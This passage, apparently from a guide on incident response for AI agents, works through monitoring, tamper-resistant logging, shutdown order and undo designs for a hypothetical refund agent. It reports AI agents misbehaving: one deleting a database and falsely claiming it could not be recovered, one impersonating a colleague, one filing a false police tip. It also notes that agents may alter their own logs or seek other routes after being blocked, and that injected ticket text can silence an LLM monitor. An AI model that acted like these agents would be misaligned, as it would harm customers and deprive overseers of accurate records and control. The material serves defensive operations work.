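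Often there is no intruder to find. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports a prediction by the Gartner analyst Craig Porter that internal policy violations, such as oversharing or misguided AI behaviour, will cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. The article gives no data to support this prediction.

### Signals that remain

SC Media offers a sample rule that raises an alert when an agent does any of these things:

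- uses its credentials from an unexpected place
- calls a tool that its task does not include
- produces more output than its past average plus three standard deviations
- makes more calls to other services than its delegation allows

For the limit on output, the retailer should set alarms on both the number of refunds and the total amount paid. Suppose the refund agent issues 30 refunds an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the alarm on the number of refunds goes off above 45 (30 + 3 × 5). A faulty agent could issue 45 refunds of $200 in an hour without setting it off, paying out $9,000 instead of the usual $1,200.

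These rules depend on a record of what each agent is supposed to do. SC Media concedes that most organisations have no registry detailed enough for this, and suggests starting with a manual list of the agents that could do the most harm. It also advises sending records of agents' activity to the existing SIEM, because nobody watches a second console.

Unusual combinations are another signal, and the retailer can use the harmful pairs in the threat model to decide which ones to look for. The refund policy already blocks a payment within seven days of a change to the payout account. An alarm could cover the following three weeks, in case a thief waits for the block to end.

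Refused attempts are easy to overlook because they cause no loss. If the agent asks for $200 for a $38 kettle and the decision point blocks it, the ticket may contain a mistake. If the agent then tries $150, $100 and $60, something is testing the limits. The retailer should count refusals per ticket, because a daily total would hide this pattern.

Some warnings come from outside. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did, and *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists user complaints and vendor alerts as ways to learn of an incident. The retailer's refund agent answers customer tickets, including ones like "I never asked you to change my payout account", so complaints about the agent need a route to a person.

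Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes a case, not involving an AI agent, in which a researcher found CISA's cloud keys in a public code repository. Nine warning emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem only when a reporter asked about it. CISA and four allied authorities now advise software suppliers to publish contact details prominently, keep security reports separate from customer support and acknowledge them ideally within two or three business days. That pace suits product flaws, but a report about a running agent should go straight to whoever is on call, because an agent that makes 20 calls a minute makes 57,600 in two days.

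### Key Practices 3 and 4: monitoring the agent and the monitors

Key Practice 3 covers monitoring for unexpected activity. According to the National Law Review, operators should monitor the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, including the agent's steps, reasoning and outputs. They should also place canaries, decoys that no legitimate task requires. The retailer could add invented customer records to its database and raise an alarm whenever the agent opens one.

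Canaries work best against bulk copying. If one record in 100 is a decoy, an agent that opens one record at random has a 1% chance of opening a decoy. The chance of opening at least one decoy rises to 63% for 100 records (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and to over 99% for 480.

Under Key Practice 4, agents must not be able to access or interfere with the monitors, and operators should have people and AI systems attack the monitors to find their weaknesses. Operators should also treat whatever a monitor reads as a possible attack on it. If the monitor is an LLM, a hidden instruction in a ticket could tell it to report nothing. A plain program that only adds up refunds would not follow such an instruction.

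A crashed monitor looks much like one with nothing to report. According to The Vanguard USA, the practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. The retailer's monitor could send a signal every minute, and the harness could pause the agent after three missed signals.

### The evidence to save before a reset

SC Media lists six kinds of evidence that ordinary incident response does not systematically collect. Applied to the refund agent, they are:

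| Record | What an investigator learns | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and context | What the agent had read before each step | Tickets, delivery notes, memory notes and standing instructions |
| Tool inventory | What the agent could have done | Its five actions and the hourly limits in force that day |
| Action log | What it did and what it tried to do | Every request, its inputs, the reply and the policy decision |
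| Delegation record | Who gave it the authority | The customer and ticket named in each token, and any sub-agents |
| Outputs and where they went | Whom the incident reached | Recipients of emails and refunds, and changes passed on to the warehouse and accounts |
| Configuration and model version | Which system acted | Harness code, settings, policy and the exact version of the model |

The agent's context is the easiest evidence to lose because this harness discards it after each ticket, so a copy has to go into the log while the agent works. Saul, in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, warns that evidence nobody collected before the incident does not exist. He recommends a reference card that lists each question an investigator might ask, the log that holds the answer and the search to run.

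NIST lists fragmented logging as one of the barriers to monitoring AI systems after deployment. The refund agent leaves records in the harness, the customer database, the payment service and the email service. Investigators can combine these records quickly only if every entry includes the ticket number and the four systems' clocks are synchronized.

They also need to trace the delegation record from the agent that acted back to the person who first authorised the work. Otherwise they may restrict the wrong identity. SC Media suggests testing this by picking any agent credential in use and checking whether the system can produce the whole delegation chain within two minutes.

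Most businesses can't supply everything listed in Key Practice 5, which covers the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), intermediate checkpoints, the environments in which the agents ran, network logs and rejected tool calls, to the extent an investigation needs them. A retailer that rents its model, for example, has no weights to save, but it can record the exact version and ask the provider to keep a copy.

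The practice also covers reasoning traces, the text in which some models work through a problem before they act. SC Media points out that most production systems do not expose a model's internal reasoning, and that nobody has verified how faithfully the available summaries reflect it. A more realistic option for a business is a decision trace, which records what the agent had available at each step, what it chose and what result it got. This is usually enough to find the step where things went wrong and the text that came before it.

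### Why the agent's word is not evidence

An agent that can write to its own log can delete or change entries, whether an attacker has misled it or it is trying to pass a test. The operator should therefore use the records of the systems that receive the agent's requests as the main record. If the agent reports 12 refunds and the payment service recorded 120, the payment service is right. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar gives the same advice and would treat an agent's account of its own actions as an unverified claim.

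Key Practice 5 calls for tamper-resistant logs with timestamps. A common method is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

*fingerprint(n) = hash(entry(n), fingerprint(n − 1))*

If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches entry 41. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the retailer should copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system every few minutes. The agent's credentials must not give access to the log or to that separate system.

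Asking the agent why it acted can still provide a lead. But the model generates a new answer when asked, and the reason it gives may be plausible but wrong, as was the Replit agent's claim that the data couldn't be recovered. Investigators should question a copy that has no tools, so that it can't issue another refund while answering.

Under Key Practice 5, people verify the key facts. Models from a different family than the original model also cross-check them, because copies of the same model may make the same mistakes.

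### Why a rerun may not reproduce the event

An agent's output varies by chance, so repeating the input may not reproduce the fault. By the time of a rerun, the database has also changed, other services may reply differently, and the provider may have updated the model.

If the harmful action occurs in one run out of 50 under identical conditions, there is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that 20 reruns would all miss it. The retailer would need 149 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A clean rerun is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe, and the original records remain the best evidence of what happened. Any reruns should use imitation tools, because the real ones would pay customers again.

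### Do the practices neglect identity logs?

The Mitiga executive objects that the layers in Key Practice 3 leave out identity, meaning the records of logins, tokens and access grants, which show what a deployed agent did through its accounts. If a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor has the record of its steps, while the customer has only the logs written by its own identity provider and services, not by the agent.

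According to Lebanon24, however, an expert at BeyondTrust considers identity the document's strongest part, although it rarely uses the word. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the document refers to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. Key Practice 6 also includes revoking credentials. The agencies therefore addressed identity, but their list of things to monitor has a gap.

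The gap matters little to a laboratory that runs its own agents in a sandbox and can record every tool call in the harness, but much more to a company that buys an agent. The company should log successful and failed logins, the issue and use of tokens, changes to permissions, and sensitive operations, all of which appear in SC Media's *Think of identity dark matter as a containment challenge*. This commentary also reports that 57% of the applications its author's company analysed bypassed the central identity provider. That firm has an interest in the subject, but whatever the exact share, a central log can't show a login that never passed through it, so some records have to come from the applications themselves.

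### Why 30 days of logs is too short

Anthropic took 72 days to discover its agent's false police tip, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia about the Medicare portal incident. The table shows when logs from the day of each incident would have expired under two plausible retention limits.

| | Police tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 18 July | 18 June |
| A 30-day log entry expires | 17 August | 18 July |
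| The operator discovers the action | 28 September | Mid-August |
| The operator notifies the other party | 7 October | 10 September |
| A 90-day log entry expires | 16 October | 16 September |

If they had kept logs for only 30 days, the police would have lost their evidence 51 days before Anthropic told them, and the Australian agency would have lost its evidence 54 days before OpenAI notified it. OpenAI would also have missed the Medicare access if it had kept its own records for only 30 days.

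Even keeping log entries for 90 days, which the TechRadar article calls typical, leaves very little time. In the Australian case, the entries would have expired six days after the notice arrived. The agency first asked OpenAI for details six days after that, on 22 September. According to the article, Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

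Saul recommends checking that logs are kept for at least the organisation's mean time to detect an incident. That minimum is too low, because evidence of the incidents that take longest to detect would be deleted before anyone found them. A year seems a reasonable minimum for the action log and delegation record, given detection delays of four months and the time an investigation takes.

Storage space rarely prevents a company from keeping full logs. If the refund agent handles 50 tickets an hour and each produces 100 kilobytes of text, a year's logs come to about 44 gigabytes, which fit on a memory stick. Privacy is a harder problem. Participants in NIST's workshop identified a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The retailer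 could keep the action log for a year without the customers' text, and keep the full text encrypted for a shorter time, with access for only a few investigators. Someone must be able to suspend automatic deletion as soon as the retailer suspects an incident. The National Law Review's lawyers advise deciding before an incident begins how to reconcile this preservation with privacy and retention rules.

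### The order of stopping

Key Practice 6 calls for automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. Closing the agent's program is not enough, because its tokens may still work and jobs it started may still be running. For the refund agent, a practical order is:

1. **Pause new work.** The harness stops taking tickets, and they wait for a clerk. This takes seconds and does almost no harm.
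2. **Block tool calls.** The enforcement points refuse every new request from the agent. If it is already doing damage, staff should take this step at the same moment as the first.
3. **Revoke credentials at their issuers.** Deleting a key from the harness does not affect a copy elsewhere. The retailer revokes its own tokens, stops the agent from renewing them, and asks the email provider to revoke that provider's key.
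4. **Find sub-agents and queued jobs.** A sub-agent may have its own token, and the payment service may hold refunds for a nightly batch. Staff should also look for new grants of access, automatic triggers and notes to other agents.
5. **Pause similar agents.** An agent with the same model, instructions or memory may have the same fault or have read the same planted text. Staff can release it once they have checked.

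Responders block an agent's calls before revoking its credentials because adding one rule at each enforcement point is faster than asking several issuers to revoke them. CISA took longer than it had expected to replace its exposed keys because its systems were complex and connected to those of federal and industry partners. An agent that is still running when its credential is rejected may also look for another way to finish its task.

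Staff may not be able to complete the third step alone. Under the practices, a laboratory should revoke the credentials it controls, according to the TechRadar article. If its agent has obtained a token for someone else's system, that system's owner has to revoke the token, and must first learn of the incident.

### How many calls the agent makes before it stops

Suppose the refund agent goes wrong and makes 20 calls a minute. Staff need 10 minutes to detect the problem and 5 to decide what to do, and its tokens remain valid for another 15. The exposure is:

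*calls = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time until the tokens stop working)*

*20 × (10 + 5 + 15) = 600 calls*

A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date keeps accepting a revoked token, which accounts for the last 15 minutes. If the service checks the token with the issuer on every call, revocation takes effect at once and the agent makes 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 calls. Blocking the agent at the enforcement points stops calls that pass through them just as quickly, but it doesn't stop a thief from using a copied token elsewhere. Checking with the issuer adds a short delay to each call, and the service has to refuse requests whenever the issuer is unavailable.

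| Arrangement | Minutes | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute tokens | 10 + 5 + 15 | 600 |
| 5-minute tokens | 10 + 5 + 5 | 400 |
| Tokens checked at every call | 10 + 5 | 300 |
| Tokens checked at every call, automatic stop | 10 | 200 |
| 15-minute tokens, problem found after eight hours | 480 + 5 + 15 | 10,000 |

At night, detection time matters more than any other factor. An alarm that wakes somebody within 10 minutes would prevent 9,400 of the 10,000 calls, while checking tokens at every call would prevent only 300.

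Halving the calls may reduce the loss only slightly. Under the threat model's original limits, the agent could issue its 120 refunds of $200 in the first six minutes, so $24,000 would be gone before anyone noticed. If it used the other 480 calls to read 436 records, one per call, and send them out in 44 emails, the disclosures would add $2,180. With 300 calls in total, they would add $815, so the worst loss would fall only from $26,180 to $24,815. Quick revocation protects customers whose records the agent hasn't reached yet, but only the refund policy and the hourly limit protect the money paid out in the first few minutes.

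### Stopping quickly without losing the evidence

Switching off the agent's computer may erase the context in its memory, the only record that shows what the agent had just read. The Key Practices recommend single-use infrastructure, which an operator discards after a task, but they also recommend that operators preserve the environment for investigators. Unless the alarm suspends automatic clean-up, the clean-up could destroy the evidence.

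Blocking tool calls resolves most of this conflict. Once the enforcement points refuse every call, the agent can do no more damage through the retailer's services while staff freeze its program and copy its memory and disk. If the copying takes three minutes, an unblocked agent could make another 60 calls. Staff should also disable accounts instead of deleting them, because deletion may remove the record of what each account could do.

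If staff can't block the calls, they should cut the power or the network connection, even though this loses evidence. They will lose much less if the logs are already stored on another system.

### The harm of halting a task midway

Stopping an agent can cause damage. Saul reports that Amazon Web Services customers often improvise during an incident, and that killing an agent corrupts the state of the systems that depend on it. In his experience, trying to contain an incident can do more damage than the attacker. His slides give no figures on how often this happens.

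If staff stop the refund agent after it has paid a customer but before it has marked the ticket as settled, a clerk may see an open ticket and pay again. Staff should refuse new calls, let any call in progress finish, and list the unfinished tickets for a clerk to compare with the payment service's records. The nightly batch needs the same care, because stopping the whole payment service would also delay refunds that clerks had approved.

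Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations which cannot see how far an AI incident extends may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Separate identities and a good delegation record let the retailer stop one agent and leave the others running. CoSAI lists milder options than stopping an agent, such as disabling a single tool, limiting the rate of requests or requiring human approval. The retailer could remove the agent's access to refunds and email but let it continue to sort tickets.

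Saul recommends a decision tree for each component, which sets out the ways to contain it, the business cost of each and who may accept that cost. The cost of a pause is easy to estimate for the refund agent. If clerks need six minutes for each of 50 tickets an hour, they work five hours at $30, or $150. Letting a faulty agent run could cost up to $55,800 an hour. If *p* is the probability that something is seriously wrong, stopping is cheaper when:

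*p × $55,800 > $150, so p > 0.27%*

Even if the likely loss were only $5,000, a 3% chance of a real fault would justify a pause. The retailer can therefore let an alarm pause the agent automatically and have a person decide when to release it. This also avoids the five-minute wait for a decision to pause. An agent that runs a factory or a hospital system would need a different calculation, because a sudden stop could injure someone.

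In CoSAI's sample division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and legal staff are consulted. If a lawyer takes an hour to reply, the refund agent has time to make another 1,200 calls. The employee on call should have written authority to pause the agent without waiting for anyone else, and the lawyers can join the discussion after it has stopped.

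## Undoing what the agent did

The refund agent makes 600 calls in the half hour before staff stop it. Stopping it prevents further damage, but the changed records, the payments and the emails remain.

### Why last night's backup is often the wrong cure

If the agent went wrong at 14:00, restoring the customer database from a copy made at 02:00 would erase twelve hours of correct changes along with the agent's wrong ones. It would not reverse the wrong refunds and emails, because the money is already in customers' bank accounts and the messages are in their mailboxes. The restored database would also no longer match the payment service's records, because it would be missing about 360 correct refunds that the agent issued between 02:00 and 14:00.

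A full restore makes sense when it would overwrite little good data, as when Replit's agent deleted a production database. When the damage is scattered among good entries, the retailer needs to undo only the agent's actions.

Restoring the agent is often not enough either. A harness can save the agent state (its context, plans, tokens and memory) and restore it later, but this doesn't affect the outside state, which is everything the agent can change beyond itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent state would not change the account's name back.

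A study of 95 failed runs of this kind of system estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These counts are approximate because an LLM judged the runs. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, which change little in the outside world. A restore would probably suffice less often for an agent that makes payments all day.

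### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The threat model divided the agent's actions into reversible, compensable and irreversible ones. The retailer can erase a reversible action, but it can only offset a compensable one with a new action, called a compensating action. For example, it can take back a refund by charging the customer, whose statement will show both the refund and the charge.

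*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three classes to test how agents recover from faults. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) divides these classes further. It separates actions that staff can always reverse from those they can reverse only under a stated condition, and actions that use something up from those whose effects leave the system.

The condition matters because an action's class can change after the agent has taken it:

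| Action | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Change a delivery address | Reversible | Compensable once a parcel has gone to the wrong address, at the cost of a replacement |
| Issue a refund | Reversible while the payment waits in a batch | Compensable after payment, or irreversible if a stranger has received and withdrawn the money |
| Delete a record | Reversible while the database keeps a hidden copy | Irreversible once every copy has gone |
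| Email one customer's data to another | Reversible while the message waits to go out | Irreversible |

A retailer should treat every delivered email as irreversible, even if nobody has opened it. Some email systems let a sender withdraw a message from a colleague's mailbox, but the retailer can't rely on this with its customers' many different providers. A correction can limit the harm of a false statement, for example by telling a customer that the promised refund isn't coming, but it doesn't help if the email disclosed data, because the recipient still knows it.

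A record is also hard to restore if somebody has edited it since the agent changed it. Suppose the agent replaces a customer's address with a wrong one, and a clerk then corrects only the house number. The old address is still in the database, but putting it back would erase the clerk's edit, which may contain newer information. Software can detect such a conflict, but a person has to decide what to put in the record.

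Whether an action can be undone can also depend on a deadline. The gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list could have got it back until the class filled up. An operator should therefore record, for each of the agent's tools, how to undo its effects and how long that remains possible.

### The saga pattern

A database can cancel a group of changes together if it hasn't yet made them final. This doesn't work well for a task that takes hours or involves several companies' systems, because each system would have to hold its changes and wait for the others. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called the saga, which splits a long task into steps that each take effect immediately and pairs every step with a compensating action.

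Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write the steps as *T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ* and their compensating actions as *C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ*. The method is:

1. **Record.** Before step *Tᵢ*, the software writes the step and its compensating action *Cᵢ* to a log, with any values that *Cᵢ* will need, such as the old address.
2. **Act.** It carries out *Tᵢ* and records the result.
3. **Continue or go back.** If *Tᵢ* succeeds, it moves on to the next step. If step *Tⱼ* fails, it runs the compensating actions for all the completed steps, starting with the latest.

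A task that fails at step *j* therefore runs as:

*T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁*

The reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose the refund agent replaces a customer's payout account with a stranger's and then pays a refund into it. If staff restore the account first, a program that reads the record to see who received the money will try to charge the customer. Staff can avoid this by trying to recover the refund first, while the record still shows where the money went.

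Messages are a sensible exception to undoing steps in reverse order. If the agent's last step was an email, strict reverse order would send the correction first, and that correction might announce a reversal that then fails. The retailer should send corrections last, when it knows what it managed to undo.

A saga also gives weaker protection than a database that cancels everything at once. Other people and programs can see each step as soon as it takes effect and may act on it before the compensating action runs.

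### How agents strain the pattern

The programmer of an ordinary saga knows the steps in advance and can write and test an undo for each. An agent chooses its steps while it works, so nobody can prepare an undo for the whole task, but the retailer can prepare one for each tool. The refund agent has five tools, and however it combines them, the log can list the matching undo for every call.

A very general tool has no single undo operation. A coding agent that can run any command may use the same tool to delete a file, change a password or start a program, and each of these must be undone differently. The operator can let such an agent work on a disposable copy of the system and keep the copy only if the result is good. The operator can also replace the general tool with several narrow ones.

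A model could write compensating actions for unforeseen steps, but it may get them wrong. To restore an address, it might use one it read in an old ticket instead of the one in the database. An agent that has lost track of a system's state, like the Google agent that destroyed a user's files, is especially unsuited to repairing it. It is safer for an engineer to write the undo action for each tool and for ordinary software to run it, with values from the database and credentials that the agent can't use.

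An agent that does a task well may also fail to recover from a fault in it. Sah and colleagues ran business tasks on two small open models, first normally and then with a fault in which an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost. The agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs, but with the fault they succeeded in only 46.72% of the runs they could complete normally. One recovery method kept a log of the agent's own calls but couldn't check with the outside service whether an action had taken effect. It recovered in 43.89% of those runs, hardly better than the 42.77% for trying again. An undo log therefore needs the result from the system that received the call, as well as the agent's record of sending it.

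Compensating actions can fail too, for instance when a customer's card has expired. Sah and colleagues list a fault during compensation as one of five points where things can go wrong, but they test only three of the others. The software should retry a failed undo a few times and, if it still fails, pass it to a person.

The hardest problem is knowing when to start undoing. A saga undoes its completed steps when a later one fails, but in an agent incident every step may have succeeded. The payment service reported no error when it paid out the wrong refunds. The retailer learns of the mistake from an alarm or a complaint, perhaps weeks after the task finished. It should therefore keep the undo log for as long as its other evidence, and not delete it when a ticket closes.

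### Going back during a task

Chang and Geng built SagaLLM to apply the pattern to a group of LLM agents. In their main example, the agents plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The user approves the plan, and the system then makes five bookings, each with a cancellation as its compensating action. If a hotel has no room, the system cancels earlier bookings where necessary and replans the affected part. It keeps a log of what has happened, stored outside the models, and records which bookings depend on which others. Separate agents with short, specialised instructions check the results.

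This design largely avoids the problem of unknown steps, because the agents finish planning before the first booking. It assumes that every booking can be cancelled, though possibly for a fee.

The tests, from March 2025, used four planning problems, two of which included an unexpected change. In one, friends are driving to a wedding when an accident triples travel times around the airport. Chang and Geng gave this problem to four LLMs without SagaLLM. DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport at 13:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. This is a good argument for keeping the log outside the model, since a system can't undo actions it has no record of. Chang and Geng claim that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but by their own account OpenAI's o1 also produced a workable schedule. They give example schedules but no success rates. The problems required only schedules,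 so the tests do not show whether cancelling real bookings would have worked.

Chen et al. (2025), in *STRATUS*, deal with agents that repair cloud services. Some of their agents detect and diagnose a failure, another tries to fix it, and an undo agent can take back the attempt. According to Kang and colleagues, the undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, a list from which it removes the latest first. The system saves a checkpoint, makes a limited number of changes and then measures how serious the service's problems are. It keeps the changes, or commits them, under a rule called Transactional No-Regression, which in simplified form is:

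*commit if severity after ≤ severity before; otherwise undo*

The agents can therefore try an uncertain repair without leaving the service worse off, as long as the undo works. On two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench, STRATUS fixed failures at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. This is the most practical evidence for undo among the research systems, because the agents had to repair running services. But these results measure successful repairs, not how often the undo agent restored the earlier state.

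The rule also needs a measure that gets worse when the agent does harm. Cloud operators have one because they already track alerts and failed components. The retailer has none for wrong refunds, which look like any other payment and raise no alert. It could use the rule for technical faults, such as a change that breaks the order system, but not for deciding whether a customer was owed money.

### Designs that make undo possible

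Much of the work of undoing an incident depends on choices the operator made long before it. Four designs are particularly useful.

With **soft deletion**, the database only hides a record when the agent deletes it, and a separate program erases it after a set time. The agent must not be able to run that program or shorten the wait. A 30-day wait would cover most accidents, but not an incident like Anthropic's false police tip, which took 72 days to discover.

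**Versioned data.** The database keeps every old value, with the time of the change, the account that made it and the ticket it belonged to. If the agent has its own identity, staff can then select its changes and leave everyone else's alone. A short program can do most of the work:

```
For each change the agent made, latest first:
  If the field still holds the agent's value,
    restore the value from before the change.
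  Otherwise,
    put the record on a clerk's list.
```

Keeping old values conflicts with privacy, because a customer may ask the retailer to erase their data. The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) points out that data can't be erased from a log that nobody can alter. The retailer could keep personal details in a separate store and put only references to them in the permanent log.

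With **staged writes**, the agent works on a copy, and its changes reach the real system only after a check. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) describes a data-analysis agent built on this principle. In each short cycle, the agent explores the data without changing anything, runs some code and checks the result. If the check fails, the system discards the new files, removes the failed attempt from the agent's memory and tries again up to twice. The system keeps earlier versions of the work instead of overwriting them.

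The check looks for program errors, has an LLM review the result, and uses a small second model to estimate how much the code depends on the evidence. That model calculates how likely the code is with and without the findings from the data. If the findings make little difference, the agent probably guessed, and the system tries again.

Sun and colleagues tested the agent on KramaBench, a set of 104 tasks that involve answering questions from large collections of files. The agent scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for Anthropic's Claude Code running on the same model, Qwen3.5. With a different model, GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%, and the average cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61. Discarding failed attempts seems to matter, since the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed work could remain in the agent's files and memory.

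These scores show that the agent gave better answers, but its work consisted only of files in its own workspace, which are easy to discard. The tests didn't cover reversing an action in somebody else's system, although Sun and colleagues' definition of a transaction includes compensating for outside effects. Staging would suit the refund agent's record changes, but it would delay each change until the check had finished.

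**Delayed sending.** Emails and payments wait in a queue before they leave. The refund agent sends two emails a minute during the incident, and staff need 15 minutes to detect the problem and decide to stop it. If they can freeze the queue at that point, the number of emails that get out is:

*emails sent = 2 × (15 − delay in minutes)*

A 15-minute delay would stop all the emails, but a ten-minute delay would let ten out. Customers would hardly notice either delay. Refunds could wait for an hour, because bank payments are often slow. But a short delay doesn't help if nobody notices the problem for eight hours, so refunds requested at night should wait until a clerk checks the list in the morning.

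### Refusing actions that have no undo

An operator can also check for an undo before allowing an action. Kang and colleagues' system POLAR, published in October 2026, does this with a table that people write by hand. For each tool that changes something, the table says which other tool would undo it, under what conditions and at what loss. Before a tool call goes through, POLAR takes these steps:

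1. It updates its picture of the current state from the database and the calls the agent has already made.
2. It searches the table for actions that would undo the proposed call, or several calls if the agent proposes more than one.
3. It scores each undo step from 0 to 1. An exact undo scores close to 1, one that leaves a loss scores less, and an action with no undo scores 0.
4. It takes the lowest score in the sequence and blocks the call if that score is below 0.80.

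In symbols, the score of an undo sequence *π* is that of its weakest step *u*:

*score(π) = min score(u), for all u in π*

POLAR never runs the undo, so a mistake in the table could let through an action that turns out to be irreversible.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models scored higher at the airline, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five of the six scored lower in the shop. There, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and POLAR blocked the model's attempts to return delivered goods 150 times. Customers had probably asked for many of those returns, so an action that is hard to undo isn't necessarily wrong.

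Even the airline result is weak evidence for the method. In a separate test, the researchers removed so much of the table that POLAR blocked almost every change, and the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The gain may therefore come from blocking more changes, whether or not they can be undone. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the task scores also don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

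The refund agent would have the same trouble as the simulated shop. If the retailer gave refunds a score of 0.90 and emails a score of 0, POLAR would allow every refund and block every email, including those telling customers their refund is on the way. The weakest-step rule could also miss the most expensive pair of actions in the threat model. Replacing a payout account can be undone exactly and a refund scores 0.90, so the pair would pass, although the retailer is unlikely to get money back from a stranger. Whoever writes the table would have to add a condition that the account hasn't changed recently.

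The table is still worth writing because it shows which tools' actions can't be undone. For those tools, a delay or a clerk's approval is usually better than a ban.

### Undoing the refund agent's 600 calls

Suppose the 600 calls consist of 420 record changes, 120 refunds averaging $80 and 60 emails. The agent had the original limits from the threat model, without the refund policy or any delay. After saving the evidence, staff list the agent's actions using records from the database, payment service and email service.

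They then have to separate wrong actions from correct ones. In a normal half-hour the agent issues about 15 refunds that customers are owed, and reversing those would cause new harm. Staff can check each refund against the warehouse's scans and the order system. If a false note in the agent's memory was the cause, they also need to know which actions followed from it. Ding and colleagues recommend that every action carry a reference to the stored information that justified it, so that staff can trace a bad entry to a limited list of actions to repair. For simplicity, assume that all 600 calls were wrong.

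| Calls | How staff undo them | Outcome | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 record changes | Restore the old values | 385 revert automatically and a clerk merges 35 | $52.50 of a clerk's time |
| 120 refunds, $9,600 in all | Charge the customers' stored cards | 108 charges succeed and 12 fail | $960 lost |
| 60 emails | Send corrections | Recipients keep the original messages | Any data the emails disclosed |

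A clerk has to check the 35 records because staff have edited the same fields since the agent changed them. This takes three minutes per record, or 105 minutes in total. If the database had not kept the old values, the clerk would have to check all 420 records, which would take 21 hours and cost $630.

For the refunds, the retailer assumes that 90% of the charges will succeed:

*loss = 120 × $80 × (1 − 0.90) = $960*

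The retailer can only guess the success rate until it tries charging the cards. Some cards will have expired, and some customers will dispute the charge. The retailer also needs to check that its terms and the law allow it to charge a stored card for this purpose, and it should tell customers before charging them.

The result depends heavily on where the money went. If the agent sent 20 of the refunds to payout accounts it had just replaced, the retailer may recover nothing from those:

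*loss = 20 × $80 + 100 × $80 × 0.10 = $2,400*

A one-hour delay on refunds would have let staff cancel all 120 before any money left, reducing the loss to zero in both cases. Raising the success rate of the charges from 90% to 95% would save only $480 in the simpler case. Delaying payments is therefore a better investment than improving recovery.

The only remedy for the emails is to send corrections. The harm depends on what the emails contained, and one email with many customers' records could do more damage than all the refunds.

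### Recovery targets that count actions

The two usual recovery targets, the recovery time objective and the recovery point objective, are set in minutes or hours, but time is a poor measure of what an agent can do. A recovery point objective of 30 minutes makes no distinction between a clerk who handles five tickets in that time, at six minutes each, and the faulty agent, which made 600 calls.

An operator should therefore also set a limit on the number of wrong actions. If the retailer will accept at most 100 and the agent makes 20 calls a minute, staff have to stop it within five minutes. If they need 30 minutes, the retailer has to slow the agent to about three calls a minute.

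One total for all actions would hide the important differences between them. A hundred changed phone numbers are a minor nuisance if the database can restore them, but a hundred emails with customers' data are a serious breach. The refund agent could have these targets:

- **Reversible actions:** staff restore all of them within four hours of stopping the agent.
- **Compensable actions:** no more than $1,000 remains unrecovered after a week.
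- **Irreversible actions:** no more than ten wrong emails leave the retailer.

In the example, the retailer would probably meet the target for reversible actions, since the clerk needs less than two hours. It would narrowly meet the target for compensable actions, with a loss of $960, and miss the target for irreversible actions by 50 emails. With a ten-minute delay on emails and a way to freeze the queue, it would have met that target too.

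Published research gives operators little help in setting such numbers. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found no measured objectives for recovery time or recovery point. Only 27 of the works offered any way to roll back, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had been corrupted, or what it cost. The researchers describe their counts as estimates and didn't try to cover every kind of agent. UndoBench has since added some recovery success rates, but for simulated faults and not for a business's own systems. For now, the retailer has to measure its own figures, for example by letting a test agent make 600 wrong calls on a copy of its systems and timing how long staff take to undo them.

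## Why restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause new harm

Once the retailer has undone what it can, staff can restore the refund agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state, but this changes nothing outside the agent. Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint, refunds $38 for a kettle and crashes before it saves another. The restored agent's context still shows the refund as unpaid, so the agent pays the customer again.

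### The output commit problem

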